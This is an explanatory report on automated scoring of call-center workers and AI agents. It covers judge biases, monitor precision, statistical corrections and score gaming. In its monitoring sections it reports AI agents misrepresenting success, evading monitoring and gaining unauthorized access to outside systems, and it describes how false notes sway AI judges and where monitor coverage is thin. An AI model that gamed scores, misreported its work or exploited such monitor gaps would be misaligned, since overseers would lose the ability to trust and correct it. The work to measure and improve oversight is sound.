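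A scorer that works well on workers' calls may judge AI output poorly. Gemini-Decision-1 ranked third of 22 in Dialpad's classification tasks but tenth as a judge, while GPT-5.6-Luna ranked tenth in classification and second as a judge. The judging ranks cover AI-written summaries as well as AI agents' logs. A call center that has tested its scorer on human workers should test it again before using it to monitor AI agents.

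Companies also use AI judges to choose between two versions of a system, and the order in which the judge sees their outputs can affect its choice. In the Dialpad test, models picked the better of two AI-written summaries, then saw the same pair in reverse order. GPT-6-Luna-Decisions chose whichever summary came first both times in 46% of pairs, and Gemini-Decision-1 did so in 26%. JEV chose whichever came second both times in 25%. Gemini-3.8-Flash preferred the same summary in both orders for 84% of pairs. A company that uses a strongly biased judge to compare two AI agents might adopt one because it was listed first. Showing every pair in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie removes most of that risk.

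### Testing each question

A scorer can do well on average across the scorecard and still get one question badly wrong, so each question needs its own set of calls with human answers. Gupta and colleagues found that a few hundred good labels were enough. If a scorer gets 87% right, the margin of error is about five percentage points on 200 calls and about 13 on 27 calls. Three people should label each call separately. If they often disagree on a question, it is probably badly worded, and the company should rewrite it or stop scoring it.

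Ahmed and colleagues go further and recommend removing subjective calls from the evaluation, or deducting the subjective scores. That would make workers' scores more consistent, but they would no longer reflect some things customers care about, such as whether the worker was kind. It may be better to keep the subjective scores for coaching but not use them to set pay.

A random sample is a poor test of how well a scorer catches rare failures. If workers skip the identity check on 2% of calls, 200 random calls will include only about four examples. The company should add calls in which it knows the worker skipped the check, and report the scorer's accuracy on those separately.

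Every question should also allow "cannot tell" and "does not apply". Most of Dialpad's decision models had a "none" option but rarely used it, so the test set should include calls where one of these two answers is correct. For an AI agent, it should include logs with missing or ambiguous tool results, and labelers should work from the same log the monitor receives.

Unsure answers can then go to a reviewer, and they shouldn't count against a worker until someone has checked them. The company has to set the threshold for each question using its own calls, because answers with a stated probability of 90% or more were 97% accurate in one of Dialpad's cases and 75% accurate in another. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the confident answers, or they will never see the mistakes among them. The workload depends heavily on the question. At JEV's rate on customer intents, a little over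 a third of answers would need review. For call outcome, most of the decision models would send at least 72% of calls to a reviewer, so the software would save little work.

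## Scores that respond to tone, identity and reputation

A scorer that gets 87% of answers right may still make more mistakes about some workers than others. Suppose the appliance shop's scorer marks Emily as having acknowledged the customer's concern, but not Priya, who handled a similar kettle refund. The two calls differ in dozens of ways, so comparing them won't show whether the name mattered. The shop can instead change only the name in Priya's transcript to Emily and score it again. In a counterfactual test like this, the tester changes only one thing that should not affect the verdict and counts how many verdicts change.

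### Counting changed verdicts

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues summarize such tests with two measures. The counterfactual flip rate is for yes/no verdicts:

*flip rate = pairs of versions with different verdicts ÷ all pairs of versions compared*

The mean absolute score difference is for numerical scores, and ignores whether a difference is positive or negative:

*mean difference = sum of the differences between paired scores ÷ all pairs of versions compared*

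Suppose the shop scores 500 refund calls twice, once with the worker named Emily and once with the worker named Priya. If 30 verdicts differ, the flip rate is 6%. The other measure is the average absolute difference between the paired scores. If the Emily versions of three calls score 80, 70 and 90 and the Priya versions score 76, 74 and 90, the absolute differences are 4, 4 and 0, and the mean is about 2.7 points.

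Both names average exactly 80 in that example. The two measures count changes in either direction, so they show that the name affects the score but not which name it puts at a disadvantage. The shop should therefore also count the flips in each direction. If 22 of the 30 go against Priya and eight go in her favor, her pass rate is 2.8 percentage points lower than Emily's. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance in about one in 60 tests.

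A scorer that passes every call has a flip rate of zero, so a low flip rate doesn't make a scorer good. The shop also needs to test the scorer with edits that should change the verdict, such as deleting the sentence in which the worker acknowledges the broken kettle.

### Eighteen models and 3,000 calls

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues ran the test on 3,000 real transcripts from 12 industries, using 30 scorecard questions and 18 language models. Averaged over all the changes they tried, the flip rate ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Larger models generally had lower flip rates. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

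| What differed between the versions | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8% |
| Worker's name, suggesting another ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Worker's name, suggesting another religion | 6.3% |
| Worker's name and pronouns, suggesting another gender | 6.8% |
| How polite the worker was | 6.9% |
| How strongly the worker expressed empathy | 7.9% |
| A summary of the worker's past scores | 9.0% |
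| Name plus religious expressions, such as "God bless" | 9.2% |
| Description of the customer, such as "VIP" | 9.6% |
| Name plus ethnic language cues, such as "Gracias" | 9.7% |
| A note from past coaching | 16.4% |

The top row is the baseline for the others. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, and on average 3.8% of verdicts flipped when nothing had changed. More than half of the flips after a change of ethnic name may therefore be noise. The coaching notes had a much larger effect, with a flip rate roughly 12 to 13 percentage points above the baseline.

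Noise also differs between models. DeepSeek-R1 flipped 10.9% of verdicts when something changed and 9.0% when nothing did, so most of its flips were probably random. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped almost as many when something changed, 10.6%, but always gave the same answer to an unchanged transcript. A company that looked only at the flip rate after a change would think the two models had the same problem.

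Rerunning an unchanged transcript is still an imperfect control. The researchers set most models to give their most predictable answer, so repeats would tend to agree, but any small edit might change a borderline verdict. A placebo edit, such as changing Emily to Sarah, would help control for this. If it flips as many verdicts as changing Emily to Priya, the scorer is sensitive to small edits, but there is no sign that it treats the two ethnic groups differently.

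The average flip rate for coaching notes, 16.4%, also understates how many calls were affected. Each call had five versions with different notes, which makes ten pairs. Four pairs differ if one version gets a different verdict from the rest, and six differ if the versions split two against three. Between 27% and 41% of verdicts therefore changed at least once across the five notes, including changes due to noise. Changing the notes also moved the score for how much the worker needed to improve by an average of 26 points out of 100, compared with 3.5 points for a change of gender.

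A worker who has often skipped the identity check is more likely to have skipped it again, which is a good reason to review more of that worker's calls. Scoring a call doesn't require that history, because the transcript already shows whether the worker did the check. If an old note lowers today's score, that score may lead to another critical note, and the worker's record gets worse without any change in the work.

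Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also told eight of the models to treat every transcript as anonymous and rely only on evidence from the conversation. Changes in the flip rate ranged from a rise of 0.3 percentage points to a fall of 4.2. The researchers fairly describe the gains as modest for most of the models. But Claude 4 Sonnet's rate fell from 5.4% to about 2.9%, not far above its noise level of 1.3%, so the instruction is worth trying.

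All three researchers work for Observe.AI, whose page *Redefining QA* advertises software that scores human workers and AI agents "on one standard." The company has a commercial interest in how people judge automated scoring, although these results are unflattering. Outsiders can't fully check them because the real transcripts are confidential.

### When tone is part of the job

The test assumes that each change is irrelevant. A model checked most of the edits for changes in meaning, and human checkers then found that about 98% of the edits that added language cues preserved the meaning. Some of the published examples are less convincing. In one call about a payment to a scammer, the version with cues for a white worker has the worker add that such stories are "a dime a dozen." A scorer that marks the worker down for poor listening may be responding to that dismissive remark rather than to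 race.

The scorecard also covers some aspects of style. Scorers are told to answer "no" to one question if the worker sounded "overly formal", so making the worker more formal could correctly change that answer. The figures for politeness, empathy and language cues may therefore overstate the bias. The figures for names, past scores and coaching notes are stronger evidence of bias, because the worker's conduct in the call stays the same.

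The empathy edits changed phrases like "I understand" to something like "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that", without changing the outcome of the customer's problem. A company that wants warmer workers should score warmth in a separate question. Otherwise an effusive apology can raise the score for solving the problem.

### Emotion scores from the voice

Products that claim to score emotion from the voice, including those behind the "friendliness" and "empathy" ratings that Christl found, usually measure pitch, loudness, speaking speed and pauses. A model trained on recordings that people labeled with emotions then turns those measurements into a label or score. Engineers can check the measurements, but the result is a guess about the speaker's state of mind, and the same cues can mean different things in different people.

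Accuracy figures from real calls are scarce. In *Real-life emotions detection with lexical and paralinguistic cues on human-human call center dialogs*, Devillers and Vidrascu (2006) tested software that classified emotions in calls to a medical emergency line as fear, anger, sadness or relief. It was right about 60% of the time from vocal cues and about 78% of the time from the words. The technology has improved since, but emergency calls also contain stronger emotions than routine customer service calls, which may make those emotions easier to detect. The software was also scored against other people's impressions of the calls, so even a perfect score would not prove that it had identified what the caller felt.

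Defenders of these tools say they help with coaching, which is plausible for simple prompts such as a reminder to slow down. Such a prompt can help even if the software doesn't recognize emotions, and a worker can ignore it. An empathy score of 62 in a performance review is different because the worker can't ignore it and a reviewer has no reliable way to check it.

European law makes a similar distinction. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as a person's voice. According to its preamble, detecting a raised voice or a whisper doesn't count as emotion recognition unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

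Under the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, also from February 2025, a call center may not use voice recognition to track its workers' emotions, such as anger. It may use emotion recognition for a worker's personal training if the results don't go to the people responsible for HR and can't affect the worker's assessment or promotion. The guidelines are not binding, and the final interpretation of the law is up to the EU's Court of Justice.

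The guidelines treat the analysis of written text as outside the ban, because text is not biometric data. So an employer could probably use a language model to rate a worker's empathy from a call transcript, even though it could not use a voice model to rate it from the recording. The worker might see little difference between the two scores. The ban also doesn't stop a call center from tracking its customers' emotions.

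Data protection law can still do so. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000. The bank's software had analyzed recorded customer-service calls for keywords and emotions, partly to identify dissatisfied customers to call back. The authority found that the bank had not properly informed callers about the analysis and had no valid legal basis for it. It ordered the bank to stop analyzing emotions. The bank's own assessment had rated the processing as high-risk.

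### AI judges and their own answers

An AI agent that works in text has a writing style, though no voice or ethnicity, and its monitor may come from the same developer or even be the same model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges favor their own work. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them.

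The researchers compared each model's ranking of its own answer with the average ranking from the other seven models. They did this because a model might rank its own answer first simply because it is the best. If a model ranks its own answer second and the others rank it fourth on average, the bias is two places. All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, even after the researchers corrected for the order in which the models saw the answers. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the two Qwen models, whose answers came last overall, ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did.

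The judges showed this bias even when the models' names were hidden. Telling them which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only 0.09 places. The cause is more likely something in the text, such as its style, formatting or way of reasoning. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference.

The result also depends on whether the tester measures scores or rankings. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. A company that uses scores to set a threshold and rankings to choose between AI agents needs to test both.

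The study appeared before physicians had finished ranking the answers, so it shows that models judge their own answers differently from how other models judge them, but not which judgments are right. Bias is the more natural explanation, since all eight models judged their own answers more favorably than the others did. In theory, though, GPT-5.6 Sol could be better than its rivals at recognizing the merits of its own answers.

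Older tests found more variation. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *UDA* (2025) reports that on one set of questions, judges' self-preference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrated their own answers. A company therefore needs to measure its own monitor's bias instead of assuming it is average.

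Longer answers also ranked higher. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places on the physicians' questions and 2.70 places in simulated conversations with patients, judged over eight turns. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because longer answers can be more complete. Self-preference was weaker in the simulated conversations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and these conversations are closer to customer service than single answers are.

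Ranking medical answers differs from looking for misconduct in a log, but it is reasonable to infer that a monitor could be too lenient towards an AI agent from its own model family, or towards one that ends each task with a long, orderly summary. Arrangements like OpenAI's use of GPT-5.4 to monitor its own coding agents need testing for such leniency.

### What an expert's note does to a verdict

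Past coaching notes had the largest effect on workers' scores. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on AI agents. Its AI judges could read the log, run code, query databases and open files to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. The researchers added a note claiming that an expert had reviewed the run and reached a confident verdict, which was always the opposite of the judge's own. They ran each case three times with the note and three times without it, and took the majority verdict from each set, which reduces the effect of noise.

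Across four judges and five sets of tasks, adding a false note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it. In one case, an AI agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived but still failed the agent because of the note.

In 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips and 75% of Opus 4.7's, the judge reached the right conclusion during its investigation and then deferred to the note. Both Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often in runs where they investigated longer, so telling such a judge to look harder is unlikely to help. The two open-weight judges had the opposite pattern, and more of their mistakes came from invented evidence or stopping too soon.

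The effect was strongest when the note stated its verdict as fact and attributed it to an expert. Even a remark from someone who admitted only skimming the log flipped about 10% of correct verdicts. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure did more damage than notes claiming success, so a bad reputation may hurt an AI agent more than a good one helps it. But the notes were about the run being judged, and Brown and colleagues did not test how a judge responds to an agent's long-term record.

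A one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews reduced Sonnet 4.6's harmful flips from 18% of correct verdicts to 5%. It also reduced helpful flips, in which a true note corrected a mistake, from 30% of wrong verdicts to 12%. Whether the warning helps overall depends on the judge's accuracy. If a judge is right in 80 of 100 cases and always gets a note contradicting it, the notes spoil about 14 correct verdicts and fix six wrong ones without the warning, compared with four spoiled and two or three fixed with it. On these figures, the warning improves accuracy for any judge that is right more than about 58% of the time, though the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note to expect.

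### Blind scoring and release tests

The simplest safeguard is to give the scorer only what it needs to answer the question. A call center can replace the worker's name with "worker" and leave out past scores, coaching notes, job titles and the customer's status. A company can remove the AI agent's name, version and audit history from the log. Masking cannot remove every cue, because phrases like "God bless" are part of the conversation and an AI agent's style is present in all its text. The medical study suggests that hiding model names alone will do little to reduce self-preference.

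Monitoring sometimes requires an AI agent's history, because the agent could spread a harmful task over several sessions that each look innocent alone. The monitor should first assess the session without that history, and a separate check can then look for patterns across sessions. The company should keep both results so that a reviewer can see whether the session itself or the agent's history caused the flag. Reviewers should also judge the transcript before they see any score, because an earlier verdict can influence people too.

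Using judges from several developers, as Ansari and colleagues recommend, dilutes self-preference. If one judge in a panel of eight ranks its own model's answer 1.22 places too high, that answer's average rank moves by only about 0.15 places. The panel costs more to run, and it won't correct a preference that all the judges share, such as one for long answers.

The company should then run flip tests before each release. For the kettle-refunding AI agent, engineers could make copies of a log with the same tool calls and results and change one thing in each:

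- the name of the model
- the length and polish of the closing message
- a note saying that the AI agent passed its last 1,000 audits
- a placebo, such as a different order number throughout

None of these should change the verdict. Another copy should keep the message that promises a refund but leave out the call to the payment system, and that copy should fail. The engineers should run every version several times and report changes from pass to fail separately from changes from fail to pass.

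Small tests will miss small biases. With 500 pairs, a measured flip rate of 6% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish from a noise level of 4%. With 3,000 pairs, the margin is less than one point. For any bias that remains, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) proposes treating the judge's measured sensitivity as uncertainty in its scores. The shop could do something similar by sending a call to a reviewer whenever changing the worker's name changes the verdict.

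A new version of the AI agent also calls for a new test of the monitor, even if the monitor stays the same. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that each release changes the outputs that a fixed judge assesses. A monitor whose scores were unaffected by the old version's terse closing messages might score quite differently when a new version writes three warm paragraphs about the customer's refund.

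## Turning imperfect scores into alerts and rates

A company can use error-prone scores to raise alerts, which send individual transcripts to a reviewer, or to calculate a rate, such as the share of a worker's calls that pass. Scoring more transcripts helps with both, but an error that hardly affects the alerts can make the rate useless.

### Five calls or 500

Suppose a worker at the appliance shop handles 80% of calls well. If a supervisor checks five random calls a month, one unlucky call moves the monthly pass rate by 20 points. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance swings:

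*standard error = √(true rate × (1 − true rate) ÷ number of calls)*

The sampling error is 18 percentage points with five scored calls but falls to 1.8 points when software scores 500, so one bad afternoon no longer determines a worker's bonus.

Now suppose the software makes mistakes with this worker's accent and marks the worker 5 points too low. The measured pass rate will center on 75% whether the software scores five calls or 50,000. More data doesn't reduce this kind of error, which statisticians call bias.

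More data can even make the bias more harmful. Suppose a colleague is just as good but has an accent the software transcribes well. With five calls each, the first worker gets the lower pass rate in 42% of months and the higher one in 28%, and they tie in the rest. With 500 calls each, the first worker has the lower rate in 97% of months, which a supervisor would reasonably take for a real difference in skill. By inference, if a monitor gives AI agents higher scores for long closing messages, scoring another million chats won't make it any fairer to a terse version of the agent.

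Partial coverage matters more for alerts than for rates. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, lists how much internal traffic the company's monitors read. They covered all of one category of agent traffic, 0.2% of miscellaneous traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of the rest. A random 0.2% of ten million transcripts is 20,000, enough to measure a 2% fault rate to within about 0.2 percentage points, but any one harmful run has only a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled. According to the post, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

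### A million transcripts

Suppose a company has a million AI agent transcripts, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) contain serious misconduct. Its monitor has 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, so it flags 800 of the bad transcripts and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Precision is therefore 800 out of 10,790, or 7.4%, and a reviewer reads 13 or 14 flagged transcripts for each real problem.

A monitor this good is realistic. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the labels came from another classifier, the 78% doesn't account for harmful conversations that both systems missed.

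The same error rates would cause little trouble with the common faults on a call-center scorecard.

| Base rate | Precision at 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 20% | 95% |
| 2% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.8% |

If workers skip a required step on one call in five, almost every flag is right. A call center looking for something rare, such as workers copying down card numbers, has the same difficulty as the AI company. Some faults of AI agents, though, are fairly common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organization Transluce, reports severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and a similar rate for evading monitoring.

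Precision measured on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in use, because misconduct is much more common in benchmarks. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built one set of 1,165 transcripts, of which 582 were harmful. On that set, the monitor in the example would have a precision of 99%. Pramod and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting recall at a false alarm rate below 10%, since neither figure depends on the base rate. But a 10% false alarm rate would be far too high for the company in the example, which would get 99,900 false flags.

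### Thresholds and reviewers

Most monitors give each transcript a suspicion score, and the company chooses the threshold for flagging it. The next table shows what happens as the company raises the threshold, assuming that the scores of harmless and bad transcripts form two bell curves of equal width, that the million transcripts arrive over a month, and that a reviewer reads 40 a day for 20 days.

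| False alarm rate | Problems flagged, out of 1,000 | All flags | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 970 | 100,870 | 1% | 126 |
| 1% | 800 | 10,790 | 7.4% | 13 to 14 |
| 0.1% | 530 | 1,530 | 35% | 2 |
| 0.01% | 290 | 390 | 74% | half of one |

Lowering the alert threshold catches more problems, but each additional problem takes more flags to find. Raising the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% adds about 34 flags for every extra problem caught, and raising it from 1% to 10% adds about 530. That many flags might be worth reviewing to catch an AI agent breaking into another company's servers, but hardly to catch a rude refund chat.

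A company with two reviewers can read about 1,600 flags a month, whatever threshold it sets. At the 1% false alarm rate, the reviewers will find about 120 real problems if they pick from the 10,790 flags at random, and more than 500 if they start with the highest suspicion scores.

Real companies have far more flags than their staff can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two per thousand. A second automated stage filters these flags, and people read about 50 of them. If one reviewer reads 40 transcripts a day, reading all the flagged transcripts would take 500 reviewers, while reading 50 takes one reviewer little more than a day. The second stage therefore makes most of the decisions about which flags are false alarms, so its recall matters as much as the first monitor's.

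Too many flags can also hold up work. In spring 2026, a person had to judge each training environment that Anthropic's automated review had flagged, and faults appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month. Reviewers had also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. Frequent requests can wear down people's attention too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts.

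### Working back from flags to a rate

In the example, the monitor flags 1.079% of transcripts, more than ten times the true rate of 0.1%. A company that knows its monitor's error rates can correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Epidemiologists use the formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. The formula uses specificity, which is 1 minus the false alarm rate.

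Flags come from bad transcripts that the monitor catches and from harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

*flagged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

*flagged rate = true rate × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)*

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

*true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)*

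With the numbers above, the corrected rate is (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00079 ÷ 0.79 = 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to AI judges and adds a confidence interval and a way to choose which examples to label to make the interval as short as possible.

When a problem is rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can greatly change the corrected estimate. If the real false alarm rate is 1.05% but the company assumes 1%, the monitor produces about 500 more false flags than expected, which the formula counts as misconduct. The estimate rises to 0.16%, more than 50% above the true rate. If the real false alarm rate were 0.9%, the estimate would be negative. People would have to label about 150,000 harmless transcripts to measure the false alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points. For a fault that occurs in 20%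 of calls, the same 0.05-point error moves the estimate only from 20% to 20.05%.

The correction sometimes produces negative rates in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to estimate how often AI models recommend items that are not in a catalog. For the film catalog MovieLens, the paper estimated specificity from three labeled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

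The correction's denominator can also cause problems when it is small, because dividing by it magnifies every other error. This denominator, called Youden's J, is recall plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect monitor and 0 for one that flags at random. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge two other models' answers to biology questions. J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, and dividing by 0.09 magnifies an error about elevenfold.

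Error rates measured on one model may therefore be wrong for another. When Fiedler used a single set of error rates to compare the two models, the wrong model came out ahead, with high confidence, in a corrected estimate for one of the two subjects. This suggests another reason to retest a monitor with each new version of an AI agent.

### Correcting the total with a random sample

Another method avoids assuming any error rates. Suppose the workers with the misheard accent take 10,000 calls, and the scorer passes 75% of them. Reviewers listen to 400 of those calls, picked at random, without seeing the scores. They pass 322 (80.5%), while the scorer passed 302 of the same 400 (75.5%). The scorer was 5 points too strict on the sample, so the shop adds 5 points to its overall figure and gets 80%:

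*corrected rate = scorer's rate on all calls + (reviewers' rate − scorer's rate on the sample)*

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023. It works even with a badly biased scorer. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the bias cancels because the scorer's average on a random sample has the same expected value as its average on everything.

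The combined estimate is more precise than the reviewers' 80.5% alone. If the scorer and the reviewers disagreed on 36 of the 400 calls, the gap between their verdicts varies less from call to call than the reviewers' verdicts do, and the standard error falls from 2.0 points to 1.5. Without the scorer, reviewers would need to check nearly 700 calls to match that precision.

A scorer that rarely matches the reviewers would add noise instead. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the scorer's contribution by an adjustable weight. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 leaves the scorer out. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and a well-chosen one makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. In Fiedler's simulations, this version's 95% intervals contained the true difference between two models about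 95% of the time, regardless of the judge's quality. Intervals from the Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates contained it less often, even with moderately good judges.

Raw scores can also show differences that don't exist. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports roughly 3.7 million simulated trials with no real difference to detect. Tests corrected with human labels kept false positives at the intended level, while tests on uncorrected judge scores did not. The correction works poorly with very few labels, so the paper's software requires at least 15.

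The correction is valid only for the group the sample came from. If the workers with that accent take a tenth of the shop's calls and the scorer treats everyone else fairly, a correction based on a sample from the whole shop would add only half a point to everybody's pass rate. The affected workers' pass rate would still be 4.5 points too low. The shop needs a separate sample for each accent it is worried about.

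Which calls people label also matters. Most of these methods assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although newer ones let earlier results guide what people label next. A company can't just reuse its reviewers' decisions on flagged transcripts, because flagged transcripts differ from the rest.

### Random flagging as a baseline

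A monitor can appear to reduce errors just by intervening often. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a simple rule-based monitor that can withhold an AI agent's answer. It intervenes after a second failed tool call, or when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. On 600 tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld 33.5% of answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

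Withholding answers at random also removes wrong ones. If the monitor had withheld a random 33.5% of answers, the share of wrong answers would have fallen to 37.1%. So about 19 points of the 23-point drop came from how many answers the monitor withheld, and only about four from which ones it chose. The rule about failed tool calls was the useful one, since 85% of the answers it withheld were on tasks the AI agent got wrong without the monitor. For the rule about numbers, the share was only 24%, well below the base rate of 56%, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented figures.

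The four points disappeared under a stricter test. The first labels came from a crude check of whether an answer shared words with the task description. Gurram rescored 475 of the tasks against what the tools should have returned. The monitor had withheld answers on 186 of them, and without the monitor the AI agent got 100 of those wrong. Choosing 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. The runs with and without the monitor were separate, and repeated runs of the same model differ on about 15% of labels, so the monitor may not be worse than chance. Gurram concludes only that the results don't support the claim that the monitor picks out wrong answers.

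The figures don't apply to current AI agents, because GPT-4o-mini is an old model and the setup caused failed calls by not showing it the format each tool expected. The comparison with random flagging is still useful. A monitor should do better than flagging the same share of transcripts at random, which has a recall equal to that share and a precision equal to the base rate.

By this test, the monitor in the million-transcript example is excellent. Flagging 10,790 transcripts at random would catch about 11 of the 1,000 problems. The monitor flags the same number and catches 800, or 74 times as many, even though 93% of its flags are false. A call-center scorer that sends 40% of calls to a supervisor and catches half of the bad ones finds only 1.25 times as many as random selection would.

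### Standing samples and cheap filters

Measuring recall requires reading transcripts that the monitor didn't flag, so the company needs to regularly draw a random sample that includes them. For rare problems, the company should sample flagged and unflagged transcripts separately.

A company can estimate the number of real problems among its flagged transcripts by reviewing a manageable random sample. In the million-transcript example, if reviewers read 1,000 random flags and find 74 real problems, the estimated total among all flags is between about 620 and 980. This method is a safer starting point than the Rogan-Gladen correction because it doesn't require knowing the false alarm rate to a twentieth of a percentage point.

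The unflagged transcripts are harder, because only about one in 5,000 is bad. One reviewer would need 125 working days to read 5,000 of them, and would have a 36% chance of finding no bad ones. Even then, the company could be 95% confident that the monitor had missed no more than about 590 problems. It could use its reviewers' time better by sampling more heavily from just below the threshold, as long as it records each transcript's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Planted violations can give it a second estimate of recall.

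Filters that need little compute leave fewer transcripts for a company's more compute-intensive monitors and its reviewers to check. After several of its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

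A first filter should be generous, because later stages can remove its false alarms but can't recover what it discards. If it keeps 95% of the bad transcripts and the next stage catches 80% of those, overall recall is 76%. Anthropic's earlier search missed an incident because it started too narrowly. The company used an AI agent to help choose about 141,000 transcripts to search, and left out a set from runs that also had internet access. That set contained the fourth incident, which Anthropic found only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator.

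Finding four known incidents out of four is weak evidence of high recall. A search with 50% recall would find all four about 6% of the time, and these were easier to find than most because Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. They were also alike, since the same outside partner built all four tests, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A better check would be to have the more expensive monitor read a random sample of the about 472 million transcripts that the filter discarded.

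## How the monitored learn to satisfy the score

A scorer's error rates hold only while the workers or AI agents it scores behave as they did when the company measured those rates. Workers whose pay depends on their scores have a reason to learn what raises them. Training an AI agent on its scores makes whatever behavior raises them more common, whether or not it helps customers. Both practices can lead to gaming, which means raising a score without doing better at what the score should measure.

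### The firm that stopped reporting false pledges

The best experiment on how monitoring changes workers' behavior took place at a fundraising company in 1994. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) describes how workers at 16 call centers phoned people to ask for charitable donations. Their bonus grew with the number of pledges, and the company paid it before any money arrived, so a worker could make up a pledge and profit from it.

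To prevent this, head office phoned some donors back. It classed a pledge as suspicious if the number was disconnected or the person denied having pledged. At the end of each week, it told workers and supervisors about the suspicious pledges and deducted them from the bonus. Each check cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to know how few checks the company needed.

The company began phoning back 25% of donors at four of the sites but secretly withheld some or all of the results from each site. One site received reports as if the company had checked 10% of pledges, two others as if it had checked 5% and 2%, and the fourth received none. Partway through the 14 weeks, the company changed these reporting rates at three of the sites. Because it had all the callback results, the company knew how many suspicious pledges each site produced, regardless of what the staff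 there could see.

The table shows how much the ratio of suspicious to verified pledges rose compared with weeks when the company reported 25% of pledges. The average ratio was about 0.02.

| Apparent share of pledges checked | Four experimental sites | All 16 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | +0.002 | +0.002 |
| 10% | +0.007 | +0.002 |
| 5% | +0.008 | +0.019 |
| 2% | +0.006 | +0.006 |
| None | +0.031 | +0.031 |

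At the four experimental sites, even a 2% checking rate prevented most of the increase. The 5% figure for all sites is less reassuring, and it comes largely from the 12 other sites, where the company had actually cut its checks to 5%.

Individual workers reacted within a week. Among 39 surveyed workers at the site with no reports, suspicious pledges rose from 81 to 124, while pledges that donors had merely reconsidered fell from 40 to 27. If bad luck had caused the rise, both kinds would probably have increased. Across the four sites, each unreported suspicious pledge in the first week was followed by 1.27 more from the same worker in the next. Some of that is habit, since a worker who cheats one week may well cheat again regardless of reporting. A stricter estimate, based only on changes in reporting and on comparing each worker with themselves, is about 0.7 more.

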